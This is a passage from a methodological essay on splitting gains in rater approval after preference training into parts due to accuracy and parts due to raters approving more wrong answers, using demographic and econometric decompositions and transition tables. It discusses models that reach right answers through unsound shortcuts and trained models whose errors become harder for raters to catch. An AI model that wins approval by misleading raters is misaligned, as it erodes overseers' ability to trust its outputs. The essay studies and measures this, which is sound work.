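| Error share among approved answers | 37.0% | 27.8% |

The last row reverses one of the earlier findings. In the original tables, the share of approved answers that were wrong fell from 33.3% before training to 27.8% after. Under strict coding, it rises to 37.0%. This assumes that none of the initial model's correct answers contain false details. In a real study, some correct answers from both models would contain them, and the same rule would need to apply to both.

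Combining this choice with the choice about refusals gives four possible results from the same answers and the same verdicts:

| Coding | Initial f | Trained f | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as wrong, lenient | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Refusals as wrong, strict | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Refusals separate, lenient | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Refusals separate, strict | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

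The false-positive rate rises in all four, but the largest rise is two and a half times the smallest. A study should fix its main coding before anyone looks at the verdicts and report the other as a check. Strict coding makes sense if a false detail could do harm, as a wrong dose would in an otherwise sound medical answer. Lenient coding is better if readers need only the main fact. (Outside these variants, the running example has no refusals or partly correct answers.)

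Published graders differ in how strictly they treat partly correct answers. Wei and colleagues require a correct reply to contain no incorrect information, and the grader in *Cortex* (2026) likewise marks an answer incorrect if it is incomplete or adds a false claim. Haas and colleagues adopted a more lenient rule and grade only the part that directly answers the question. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a fourth grade for accurate and nearly complete answers at the wrong level of detail.

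Neither coding works well for long answers, which can contain dozens of factual claims. Strict coding penalises length. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors about 82% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 55% of the time. A model that learned to write longer answers because raters like them would seem less accurate than before, even if each claim was just as reliable. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers based on supplied documents, takes the strict approach and tests whether the whole answer stays grounded in its document (*Thomson*, 2026).

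Claim-by-claim scoring, used by the 2023 method FActScore, avoids this by splitting an answer into separate statements and checking each one. The result is the share of claims that are true, which is 98% in both of the cases above. But a rater who gives one verdict on the whole answer hasn't said which claims they believed, so there is no false-positive rate for claims unless raters also judge them one by one. That takes more work and may make raters more careful than usual, in which case the rate no longer reflects what they would normally miss. A quicker compromise is to mark in advance the few claims that matter for each question and apply strict coding to those.

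### Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such solutions from a small model trained only on whether its final answers were right, and sorted the flaws into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another was numerical coincidence, such as "cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. A third was the "miracle step", a jump to the right result with no derivation. Mang and colleagues also asked the model for answers without any reasoning. On problems where its solutions had contained miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flaw.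 They take this as a sign that the model had memorised many of the answers.

They then gave stronger models 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. The rate of unsound solutions was 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because of how they chose the questions, these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in general. (They call these solutions "false positives", a different sense of the term from the one here.)

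Ren and colleagues used a broader set of problems and found that shortcuts were more common on harder ones. The rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. These rates are probably underestimates, since the automated judge missed many of the cases that experts found.

Unsound reasoning affects the four-row table only if raters judged full solutions. In that case, an approved unsound solution contains a flaw they missed, and strict coding should count it as an undetected error. Ren and colleagues found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers relied on shortcuts, depending on the model. If the share among the trained model's 650 correct answers fell in that range, and raters approved unsound solutions as often as sound ones, the model's false-positive rate would rise from 60%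 to between 63% and 71%. The choice of coding would make much less difference on easy questions.

Ren and colleagues also tried to discourage shortcuts by telling a model to avoid them and allowing it to abstain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, their strongest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3% and raised abstentions from 0% to 27.3%. Counting abstentions as errors would make the error rate rise from 49.4% to 62.7%, but the share of problems the model actually answered wrong fell to 35.4%. Correct answers with sound reasoning fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

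## Splitting the approval gain

In the running example, raters approve 600 of the initial model's answers and 756 of the trained model's, a gain of 156 answers or 15.6 percentage points. The count split divides the extra approved answers into correct and wrong ones, and correct answers make up 94% of the gain. The rate split estimates how much of the gain comes from higher accuracy and how much from changes in the shares of correct and wrong answers that raters approve. It attributes 31% of the gain to higher accuracy, which doesn't conflict with the 94% because the two splits measure different things.

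### The count split

The count split needs only the "Rater approves" column of each four-cell table:

| | Initial model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and correct | 400 | 546 | +146 |
| Approved and wrong | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| All approved | 600 | 756 | +156 |

In symbols, with Δ for the trained model's figure minus the initial model's,

ΔA = Δ(c·s) + Δu

which is 14.6 + 1.0 = 15.6 points. Correct answers make up 146 of the 156 extra approvals, or 94%.

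Someone who relies on approved answers can use this split to see how many of the additional ones are correct and how many are wrong. It requires no assumptions beyond the gold labels. The 146 and the 10 are net changes, though, so they don't identify 156 particular answers. Training may have turned some approved correct answers into wrong ones while adding a larger number of correct ones.

The count split also ignores how many wrong answers the raters had a chance to approve. The initial model gave 500 wrong answers, and raters approved 200 of them, or 40%. The trained model gave 350. At the same 40% rate, raters would have approved 140 of these, 60 fewer than before training. They approved 210, so the increase of 10 understates how much more often they approved wrong answers.

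Different changes in accuracy and approval rates can produce the same counts. Suppose the trained model had reached an accuracy of only 60%, with the same 546 approved correct answers and 210 approved wrong ones. The count split would still be 146 and 10, but raters would have approved 91% of the model's correct answers and 52.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 84% and 60% in the actual example.

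### The rate split

The rate split uses the formula for approval, A = c·s + (1 − c)·f, to calculate how much each of the three rates, c, s and f, contributed to the gain.

1. Find the change in each rate. Accuracy rose by 15 points, the true-positive rate by 4 and the false-positive rate by 20.
2. Average the two models' values of the quantities that determine how much each change matters. The gap s − f was 40 points for the initial model and 24 for the trained one, so its mean is 32. The mean share of correct answers is 57.5%, and the mean share of wrong answers is 42.5%.
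3. Multiply each change by its average and add the results:

ΔA = Δc × mean(s − f) + mean(c) × Δs + mean(1 − c) × Δf

| Source of the gain | Calculation | Points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | 0.15 × 0.32 | 4.8 | 31% |
| Higher true-positive rate | 0.575 × 0.04 | 2.3 | 15% |
| Higher false-positive rate | 0.425 × 0.20 | 8.5 | 54% |
| Total | | 15.6 | 100% |

The change in accuracy is multiplied by the gap s − f, as in the rearranged formula for approval. A rise in s increases approval only of correct answers, and a rise in f increases approval only of wrong ones. When the multipliers are averaged, the three parts always add up to the full change in approval.

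Over half of the gain therefore comes from raters approving a larger share of wrong answers. In the variant with 60% accuracy, the three parts would be about 3.9, 6.1 and 5.6 points, and the largest would come from raters approving a larger share of correct answers.

These parts are arithmetic and don't establish causes. Das Gupta (1993) points out in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, that the effects in such a split describe associations, and that hidden factors may lie behind them. The higher false-positive rate accounts for 8.5 points of the rise in approval, but the rate may have risen because wrong answers became more persuasive, or because the trained model's remaining mistakes are on questions where mistakes are harder to spot.

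### Why correctness gets 94% in one split and 31% in the other

Accuracy affects both kinds of approved answer. It adds correct answers, some of which raters approve, and it removes wrong answers, some of which they would have approved. Separating these two effects gives a table that contains both splits, with all figures in points:

| Source | Approved correct answers | Approved wrong answers | Total |
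|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | +12.3 | −7.5 | +4.8 |
| Higher true-positive rate | +2.3 | 0 | +2.3 |
| Higher false-positive rate | 0 | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Total | +14.6 | +1.0 | +15.6 |

The bottom row is the count split and the right-hand column is the rate split. The 12.3 is the 15-point rise in accuracy multiplied by the average true-positive rate (82%), and the 7.5 is the same rise multiplied by the average false-positive rate (50%).

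Subtracting two amounts from 14.6 points gives 4.8. The first is the 2.3 points that came from raters approving a larger share of correct answers, which higher accuracy did not cause. The second is the 7.5 points of approved errors that higher accuracy removed. The count split includes that reduction under wrong answers, where it nearly cancels the 8.5 points added by the higher false-positive rate.

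So the count split combines 85 extra undetected errors and 75 avoided ones into a net increase of 10. The net figure may matter most to someone deciding whether to use the trained model, but anyone checking whether raters have become worse at catching mistakes needs to know about the 85 extra errors.

The phrase "the part due to correctness" could refer to either split, so a study should avoid it. "Correct answers make up 94% of the additional approvals" and "higher accuracy accounts for 31% of the gain, at average approval rates" are both accurate and hard to confuse with each other.

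### How the weights change the rate split

The averages in the rate split are a choice. Accuracy's part could instead be the 15-point rise multiplied by the initial model's gap of 40 points, which gives 6.0, or by the trained model's gap of 24, which gives 3.6. The other two parts also depend on whose accuracy we use:

| Weights | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
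| Initial model's throughout | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Trained model's throughout | 3.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| Average of the two | 4.8 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Only the last row adds up to the actual gain. The first row is 2.4 points too high and the second is 2.4 points too low, because accuracy and the approval rates changed together. A higher false-positive rate adds less approval when there are fewer wrong answers, and higher accuracy adds less when raters approve more of the wrong ones. Some analysts report this remainder as a separate interaction term.

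One can also make the parts add up without averaging, by supposing that the changes happened in sequence. If accuracy rose first, it contributed 6.0 points, and the changes in s and f then contributed 2.6 and 7.0. If accuracy rose last, it contributed 3.6 points, after 2.0 from s and 10.0 from f. Both sequences give 15.6, and the averaged split lies halfway between them. The false-positive rate has the largest part in both, but the claim that it accounts for over half of the gain holds only in the second, where its share is 64%. In the first it is 45%. (If s and f change at different times, with accuracy between them, accuracy's part can be as low as 3.0 or as high as 6.6.)

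In *Components of a Difference between Two Rates* (1955), the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part from their composition and a part from the rates within each group. For instance, one population can have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old, or because people of the same age die more often. In the running example, the two models correspond to the populations, correct and wrong answers to the age groups, and the approval rate to the death rate. Kitagawa's method would attribute 4.8 points to composition and 10.8 to the rates within groups. The rate split divides those 10.8 points into 2.3 for correct answers and 8.5 for wrong ones.

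Kitagawa used averages as weights. Das Gupta quotes her as saying that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent", and since both change over the period, the average composition is a logical weight for summarising changes in the rates. Das Gupta illustrates the alternative, using the starting year's values as weights, with the US birth rate, which fell by 3.536 births per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard for both parts, changes in birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's make-up for 0.620, which add up to 0.024 too much. Averaging takes half of this excess from each part, leaving 2.928 and 0.608. The choice of weights hardly matters there, since the excess is less than 1% of the fall. In the running example the excess is 15% of the gain, because training changed both accuracy and the false-positive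 rate a great deal.

In 1973 two economists published a version based on regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, used it to study how much of a wage gap comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and how much from differences in the pay associated with those characteristics. Neither cited Kitagawa. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that her method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The rate split meets all three conditions. Like Kitagawa's method, it also has the practical advantage of needing only the proportions, not the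 data on each answer.

Economists face the same choice of weights. In *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (2009), Oaxaca calls it the index number problem and lists several solutions. Reimers gave the two groups equal weight, while Cotton weighted them by size. Both methods give the same result in the running example because each model answers 1,000 questions. Another option is to pool all the answers and calculate one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate. In the example, these are 82.3% and 48.2%, which would make the part of the gain due to accuracy 5.1 points.

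Equal weights are a sensible default because they treat the two models alike and leave no remainder. But they are a convention, and some questions call for other weights. One such question is what approval would have been if training had improved accuracy but left the raters' approval rates unchanged. The answer is 66.0%, a gain of 6.0 points. A study can report the averaged split alongside the results of both sequences, so that readers can see how much the split depends on the weights.

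### Splitting a regression

A researcher might regress approval on a variable that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The constant is then the false-positive rate f, and the coefficient is the gap s − f. This is the same relation as before, written as A = f + c·(s − f), but splitting the rise in approval term by term gives 20.0 points for the constant, 4.8 for accuracy and −9.2 for the coefficient. If the variable is instead 1 for wrong answers, the constant is the true-positive rate s, and the split is 4.0 points for the constant, 4.8 for accuracy and 6.8 for the coefficient.

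Accuracy's part is the same under both codings, and the other two parts add up to 10.8 points in each. How those 10.8 points divide depends entirely on which kind of answer the researcher coded as 0. Oaxaca gives an example from the salaries of male and female professors. Their characteristics left 9.0 log points (roughly, per cent) of the gap unexplained, whichever category of degree was the baseline. The contribution of the highest degree to that unexplained part was −19.3 with one baseline and −1.1 with another.

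The higher false-positive rate added 8.5 points to approval, but someone who reads "the constant contributed 20 points" in a regression table might think it added 20. The three-part formula avoids this misreading by using separate terms for correct and wrong answers.

Adding variables such as answer length may also break the standard method's assumption that approval depends linearly on the variables. The assumption always holds when the only variable is whether the answer is correct. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, warn that common ways of extending the method to nonlinear relations can attribute a difference to the wrong source.

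### When percentage shares mislead

Percentages are a natural way to report a split. Blinder, for example, attributed 70% of the wage gap between white and black men to discrimination. Percentages work reasonably well when the total is large and all the parts have the same sign.

Consider a different training run that starts from the same initial model. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the true-positive rate stays at 80%, and the false-positive rate falls from 40% to 32%. By any standard this is a good result, with more correct answers and raters who catch more of the mistakes. Approval barely changes, from 60.0% to 60.8%:

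| Part | Points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | +4.4 | 550% |
| Higher true-positive rate | 0 | 0% |
| Lower false-positive rate | −3.6 | −450% |
| Total | +0.8 | 100% |

The count split is no better. Approved correct answers rise by 80 and approved wrong ones fall by 72, so their shares of the gain are 1,000% and −900%. The shares are also unstable. If raters had approved 4 fewer wrong answers out of 1,000, the gain would have been 0.4 points and accuracy's share about 1,100%, even though its part in points would have barely changed. If the gain had been zero, the shares would have been undefined.

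Such a case can occur in real training. In one version of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of answers that raters were likely to approve. Correctness increased, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

Das Gupta suggests ignoring the percentage for a negative part and reading its size from the other columns. That is adequate when the negative part is small, as in his comparison of birth rates in Chile and Austria, where the parts were 10.440, 10.559 and −0.666, out of a difference of 20.333. It isn't enough for the training run above, because the 550% is just as misleading as the −450%. It is safer to give every part in points and add percentages only if all the parts are positive and the total is well above zero.

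### Recovering the split from published totals

Many studies don't publish the four-cell table, but you can reconstruct it if a study gives approval, accuracy and the rater error rate for the same answers.

Approval and accuracy alone don't determine the undetected-error share. For the trained model, 75.6% approval and 65.0% accuracy are compatible with any share from 10.6% to 35.0%.

The rater error rate settles it, because it counts both undetected errors and rejected correct answers:

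E = u + (rejected correct answers)

Approval exceeds accuracy by the difference between them, because each approved wrong answer raises approval above accuracy and each rejected correct answer lowers it:

A − c = u − (rejected correct answers)

Adding the two equations cancels the rejected correct answers and leaves A + E − c = 2u, so

u = (A + E − c) / 2

The approved correct answers are the rest of the approved answers, A − u, which gives

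approved correct answers = (A − E + c) / 2

For the running example:

| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (A) | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Rater error rate (E) | 30.0% | 31.4% |
| Accuracy (c) | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| u = (A + E − c) / 2 | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Approved correct = (A − E + c) / 2 | 40.0% | 54.6% |

These values match the original tables, and subtraction gives the count split. The false-positive rate is u divided by 1 − c, and the true-positive rate is the share of answers that are correct and approved, divided by c. For the trained model, these rates are 0.21 / 0.35 = 60% and 0.546 / 0.65 = 84%, so the rate split can be calculated too.

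The formulas fail if the three figures cover different sets of answers, for example if accuracy comes from the full test set and approval from a rated sample. They also fail if raters could choose "unsure" and the study leaves those answers out of the error rate but keeps them in the approval rate.

If a study rounds all three figures to whole percentages, each can be off by up to half a point, so u can be off by up to 0.75 points and the change in u by up to 1.5. Undetected errors rise by only 1.0 point in the running example, so a reader couldn't tell from the rounded figures whether they had risen or fallen.

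The error rate can never be smaller than the absolute difference between approval and accuracy, so comparing the two can catch some mismatches. Suppose a paper reports 70% approval, 60% accuracy and a 5% error rate. The formula puts approved correct answers at 62.5% of the total, but only 60% of the answers are correct. At least one of the three figures must therefore be wrong or come from a different set of answers.

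## Following each question from before to after training

Both splits use only totals, so we can't tell from them whether the trained model still gets the same questions right. With accuracies of 50% before training and 65% after, anywhere from 0 to 350 of the 1,000 questions could have gone from right to wrong. Because both models answered the same questions, we can pair their answers and compare each question before and after training.

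### The transition table

A transition table sorts the questions by whether the initial model and the trained model each answered correctly. A question is "fixed" if only the trained model got it right, and "lost" if only the initial model did.

| | Questions | Approved, initial model | Approved, trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 430 | 344 (80.0%) | 366 (85.1%) | +22 |
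| Fixed | 220 | 55 (25.0%) | 180 (81.8%) | +125 |
| Lost | 70 | 56 (80.0%) | 42 (60.0%) | −14 |
| Both wrong | 280 | 145 (51.8%) | 168 (60.0%) | +23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 756 | +156 |

Each question belongs to exactly one row, so the four changes add up to 156 without any choice of weights.

Questions that changed between right and wrong account for 111 of the extra approvals (125 − 14), or 11.1 points. The rate split attributed only 4.8 points to higher accuracy because it used an average gap of 32 points between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. On the 220 questions that went from wrong to right, approval rose by 57 points, because raters had approved few of the initial model's wrong answers to those questions.

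The table also breaks down the net increase of 10 undetected errors. Training removed 55 by correcting the model's answers. Among questions answered incorrectly both before and after training, raters approved 23 more answers after training. Another 42 undetected errors appeared on questions that the initial model had answered correctly.

Those 42 are easy to overlook because approvals in the "lost" row went down. On each of these questions, the trained model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rater approved the wrong one. At least 28 of the correct answers had also been approved (56 + 42 − 70), so raters accepted both the right and the wrong answer on those questions. A reviewer should read these pairs first, because the initial model's answer shows what a correct one looks like and a mistaken gold label would probably stand out.

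Lost questions may also cluster by topic. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small open model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The newer version improved overall and made net gains in economics, law and psychology, but its answers to physics questions got worse more often than they got better.

### The composition effect in the false-positive rate

The false-positive rate rose from 40% to 60%, but more than half of that rise comes from a change in which answers count as wrong:

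| Wrong answers included | Approved | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, all questions it got wrong | 200 of 500 | 40.0% |
| Initial model, both-wrong questions only | 145 of 280 | 51.8% |
| Trained model, both-wrong questions only | 168 of 280 | 60.0% |
| Trained model, all questions it got wrong | 210 of 350 | 60.0% |

Leaving out the 220 fixed questions raises the initial model's rate by 11.8 points. On the 280 questions both models got wrong, the rate rises by another 8.2 points from the initial model to the trained model. Adding the 70 lost questions doesn't change the trained model's rate, because raters approved 60% of those answers too.

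The 11.8 points are a composition effect. Training fixed the errors that were easiest to spot, of which raters had already caught 75%. The errors that remained were ones that raters had missed more than half the time even before training. (Differences in difficulty between questions often produce effects like this.)

The rate split attributed 8.5 points of the approval gain to the higher false-positive rate. If those points are divided in the same proportions, about 5.0 come from composition and 3.5 from raters approving more wrong answers on the same questions. Composition has a smaller, opposite effect on the true-positive rate. That rate rose by 4.0 points overall but by 5.1 on the both-right questions, because raters approved slightly fewer of the correct answers on newly fixed questions.

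### What the both-wrong questions leave out

The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin described the general form of this comparison in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). Suppose a drug keeps very ill patients alive. Average quality of life among survivors may then fall even though the drug harmed nobody, because the survivors now include people who would otherwise have died. A fair comparison covers only patients who would survive with or without the drug. Frangakis and Rubin use the term "principal strata" for groups like this one, which are defined by what would happen under each treatment.

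In a medical trial, researchers cannot observe these groups directly because each patient receives only one treatment. Here, both models can answer every question, so the rows of the transition table are the groups, at least as far as we can tell from one answer per model.

Wen and colleagues' false-positive rate covers only questions both models got wrong, so fixing easy questions can't raise it. But it excludes new errors. If raters had approved all 70 new errors instead of 42, the trained model would have 238 undetected errors instead of 210, and the rate would still be 60.0%. It also excludes the 55 undetected errors that training removed.

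The both-wrong rate isn't suitable for ranking training runs either. A run that fixes more questions leaves a smaller and probably harder set of both-wrong questions, so its rate could be higher just because it fixed more. One could instead compare several trained models on the questions they all got wrong, or report each model's full transition table.

When both models answer a question wrong, they may make different mistakes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that changes from one wrong answer to another matter to users, who may have learned to work around the old model's mistakes, and they propose a measure that also counts these changes. It would help to divide the 280 questions by whether the trained model repeats the initial model's wrong answer. If raters approve the same wrong answer more often after training, the new wording or explanation may have persuaded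 them. If the wrong answer is different, the new mistake itself may be harder to spot.

### Flips that happen by chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Suppose it answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and gives one answer before training and an independent one after. Even if training changed nothing, the question would have a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of going from right to wrong and counting as lost, and the same chance of going from wrong to right and counting as fixed. In total, 42% of such pairs would have one right answer and one wrong one.

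A baseline table shows how many flips to expect from chance. To make one, run the initial model twice, have raters judge both sets of answers, and treat the second run as if it came from a trained model. Suppose the initial model always gets 440 of the 1,000 questions right and another 440 wrong, and answers the remaining 120 correctly half the time. With invented approval counts, the average result would be:

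| | Questions | Approved, first run | Approved, second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 470 | 376 | 376 | 0 |
| "Fixed" | 30 | 9 | 24 | +15 |
| "Lost" | 30 | 24 | 9 | −15 |
| Both wrong | 470 | 191 | 191 | 0 |

Against this baseline, the 70 questions lost in training are 40 more than chance would produce. That is only a rough estimate, because the trained model may be more or less consistent than the initial one. Running the trained model twice as well would help. (Whether the difference is larger than sampling error is a matter for a significance test.)

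Newly correct answers are likely to include some lucky ones, so they are less stable than other correct answers. Zhang's abstention experiment is consistent with this. The vision-language model had gained 57 correct answers in an earlier stage of training. After one method of abstention training, it lost 62 correct answers, including 17 of the 57. It also corrected 41 other answers, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 points, which hides most of the change. The 57 answers are a small sample from only 28 groups of related questions.

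Asking each question several times reduces chance flips. Suppose we count a question as right when most of its answers are right. For the question with a 70% success rate, two sets of three answers give different results 34% of the time, and two sets of nine differ 18% of the time. So three answers help only a little on the questions whose answers vary most.

Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and used the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology, to decide which questions' success rates had really changed. The index divides the change in success rate by its standard error, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. Cacioli then compared these results with single answers from the two Llama versions. Those answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Of the 329 questions whose single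 answers flipped, 83 showed no reliable change. Of the 425 that had reliably changed, 179 did not flip. These proportions are approximate because the paper gives the number of reliable changes for this pair as 426 in one place and 591 in another. They still suggest that single greedy answers don't reliably show which questions changed. Greedy decoding makes a model repeat its answer, but a tiny change in the model can switch that answer when two are almost equally probable.

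Cacioli estimates that three samples per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90. But this estimate is for the whole set of questions, over half of which the models answered either always correctly or always wrongly. The questions they sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong need more samples.

To avoid paying people to rate ten answers to every question, a study can use an answer key or test suite to grade many answers per question, then sort the questions by each model's success rate. Raters then see one new answer to each question from each model. Because these answers aren't used in the sorting, a lucky one can't put its own question in the wrong group.

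Repeated sampling still doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular training run. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report that two image classifiers, identical except for their random starting values, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained a language model with a different random seed, and on each of four tasks between 2.3% and 4.2% of all test items went from right to wrong. The equivalent check here is to repeat the preference training with a new seed, which takes far more compute than sampling the same model again.

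### Negative flip rates

Yan and colleagues introduced the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. In the running example, the 70 lost questions are negative flips, but researchers divide this count by different totals:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 70 / 1,000 | 7% |
| Share of the initial model's correct answers | 70 / 500 | 14% |
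| Share of the trained model's errors | 70 / 350 | 20% |
| Relative to two unrelated models | 0.07 / (0.50 × 0.35) | 40% |

Yan and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, use the share of all questions, which makes it easy to connect flips to accuracy, since here 22 points fixed minus 7 points lost gives the 15-point gain. The 14% is more relevant to someone who relies on the initial model's correct answers and wants to know how many an update would make wrong. The 20% is the share of the trained model's mistakes that are new, which is useful when reviewing those mistakes.

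A model that makes more errors has more chances to produce flips, and the relative rate, also from Yan and colleagues, adjusts for this. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the trained model would get 35% of the initial model's 500 correct answers wrong, or 175. It actually got 70 of them wrong, so the relative rate is 70/175, or 40%.

All of these figures could appear under the name "negative flip rate", so the denominator needs checking before any comparison. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the old model's correct answers. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

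| Benchmark | Type of question | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | 10.1% | 14.0% |

The 29.3% on MMLU-Pro is for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Those 365 are 12.2% of all 3,000 questions. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, so Qwen3 must also have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. The 55.2% on MATH is for an update of Mistral that raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

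Guessing probably explains some of these flips. The models scored close to the 25% expected from random choice on GPQA, and a model that guesses among four options would get three quarters of its lucky answers wrong on a second attempt. Sheng and Lu also found that the old model's confidence predicted fairly well which correct multiple-choice answers would be lost, as expected if the model had only slightly preferred many of those answers to the alternatives. The relationship was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. All the answers came from greedy decoding, so there is no baseline for how often each model's answers would change between repeated samples.

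These updates combined many changes, so the rates don't isolate the effect of preference training. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating it by comparing models before and after two common forms of preference training, PPO (a reinforcement-learning method) and direct preference optimisation, on four datasets. Without any countermeasure, between 19.4% and 55.9% of answers were negative flips. However, the study counted a flip whenever a reward model or a language-model judge rated the trained model's answer below the initial model's, whether or not either answer was correct. The rate also depended heavily on the judge. For one model trained with direct preference optimisation, it was 55.9% with the reward model as judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% with Llama 3 70B.

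The reported accuracy figures give a lower bound on the number of correct answers lost. The change in accuracy equals the share of questions fixed minus the share lost, so the share lost is at least as large as any fall in accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 39.9% to 34.6% after PPO and to 5.5% after direct preference optimisation. The trained models must therefore have lost at least 13% and 86% of the initial model's correct answers, respectively. Some of the larger loss may have come from answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. The models were also small and from 2024, so the figures are better evidence that preference training can make a model lose many correct answers than of how many it usually loses.

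### Splitting a pairwise win rate

Many studies show raters both models' answers to a question and ask which is better, instead of asking whether each answer is correct. The main result is then the trained model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose its answer. With gold labels for both answers, we can calculate the win rate separately for each row of the transition table. Here are invented results for the running example:

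| | Questions | Wins for trained model | Win rate | Wins above an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 430 | 258 | 60.0% | +43 |
| Fixed | 220 | 165 | 75.0% | +55 |
| Lost | 70 | 30 | 42.9% | −5 |
| Both wrong | 280 | 182 | 65.0% | +42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 635 | 63.5% | +135 |

The trained model has 635 wins, 135 more than an even split would give it. Of those 135 extra wins, 85 come from questions on which training did not change whether the answer was right, so most of the excess over 50% in its 63.5% win rate does not reflect improved correctness.

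A win on a lost question means the rater chose a wrong answer over a correct one. The "lost" row lowers the total by only 5, but it includes 30 of these wins. In one respect they are worse than ordinary undetected errors, because the rater saw a correct answer next to the wrong one and still chose the wrong one. If these comparisons go into further training, they also teach the reward model to prefer the wrong answers.

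When both answers to a question are wrong, a win is weaker evidence of an undetected error than an approval is, because the rater has to choose one answer and may know that both are wrong. The 182 wins in that row therefore can't replace the 168 approvals in the original table.

Comparing the fixed and lost questions helps to separate the appeal of a correct answer from the other attractions of the trained model's answers. On the fixed questions, the odds of a win for the trained model are 3 to 1. On the lost questions, where the initial model has the correct answer, they are 3 to 4, or 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, differences in reward add up, so their effects on the odds multiply. If correctness multiplies the odds by k and everything else about the trained model's answers multiplies them by m, then

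m × k = 3 and m / k = 0.75

which gives m = 1.5 and k = 2. A correct answer doubles the odds of being chosen over a wrong one, and coming from the trained model raises them by half, whatever the answer's correctness. Odds of 1.5 correspond to a win rate of 60%, which matches the both-right questions. The 65% on the both-wrong questions is a little higher than this simple model predicts.

The calculation assumes that correctness is equally easy to recognise on fixed and lost questions. But training may fix obvious mistakes and introduce subtle ones, which would make m too high. Chance flips matter less here because a lucky correct answer is still correct when the rater sees it.

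Ties need a consistent rule. Zhu and colleagues ignored reward differences smaller than 0.1, so their win rates and flip rates don't add up to 100%. A tie can count as half a win for each model or go in a separate column, but dropping ties would change the number of questions in each row.

The question put to raters also matters. If they only say which answer they prefer, the wrong answer to a lost question could win even though they noticed the error, because they liked the rest of it better. Asking them separately which answers are correct would distinguish these cases from missed errors and provide the verdicts needed for the original transition table.

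## Separating easy from hard questions

When training fixes mostly easy questions, the composition effect can raise the false-positive rate even though raters have become better at catching errors on both easy and hard questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison goes one way within every group and the other way once the groups are pooled. The both-wrong comparison addresses this by leaving out every question that either model got right. Grouping the questions by difficulty also addresses it, but keeps all the errors.

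### How the pooled rate can rise while both groups' rates fall

Take an invented example, separate from the running one, with 600 easy and 400 hard questions:

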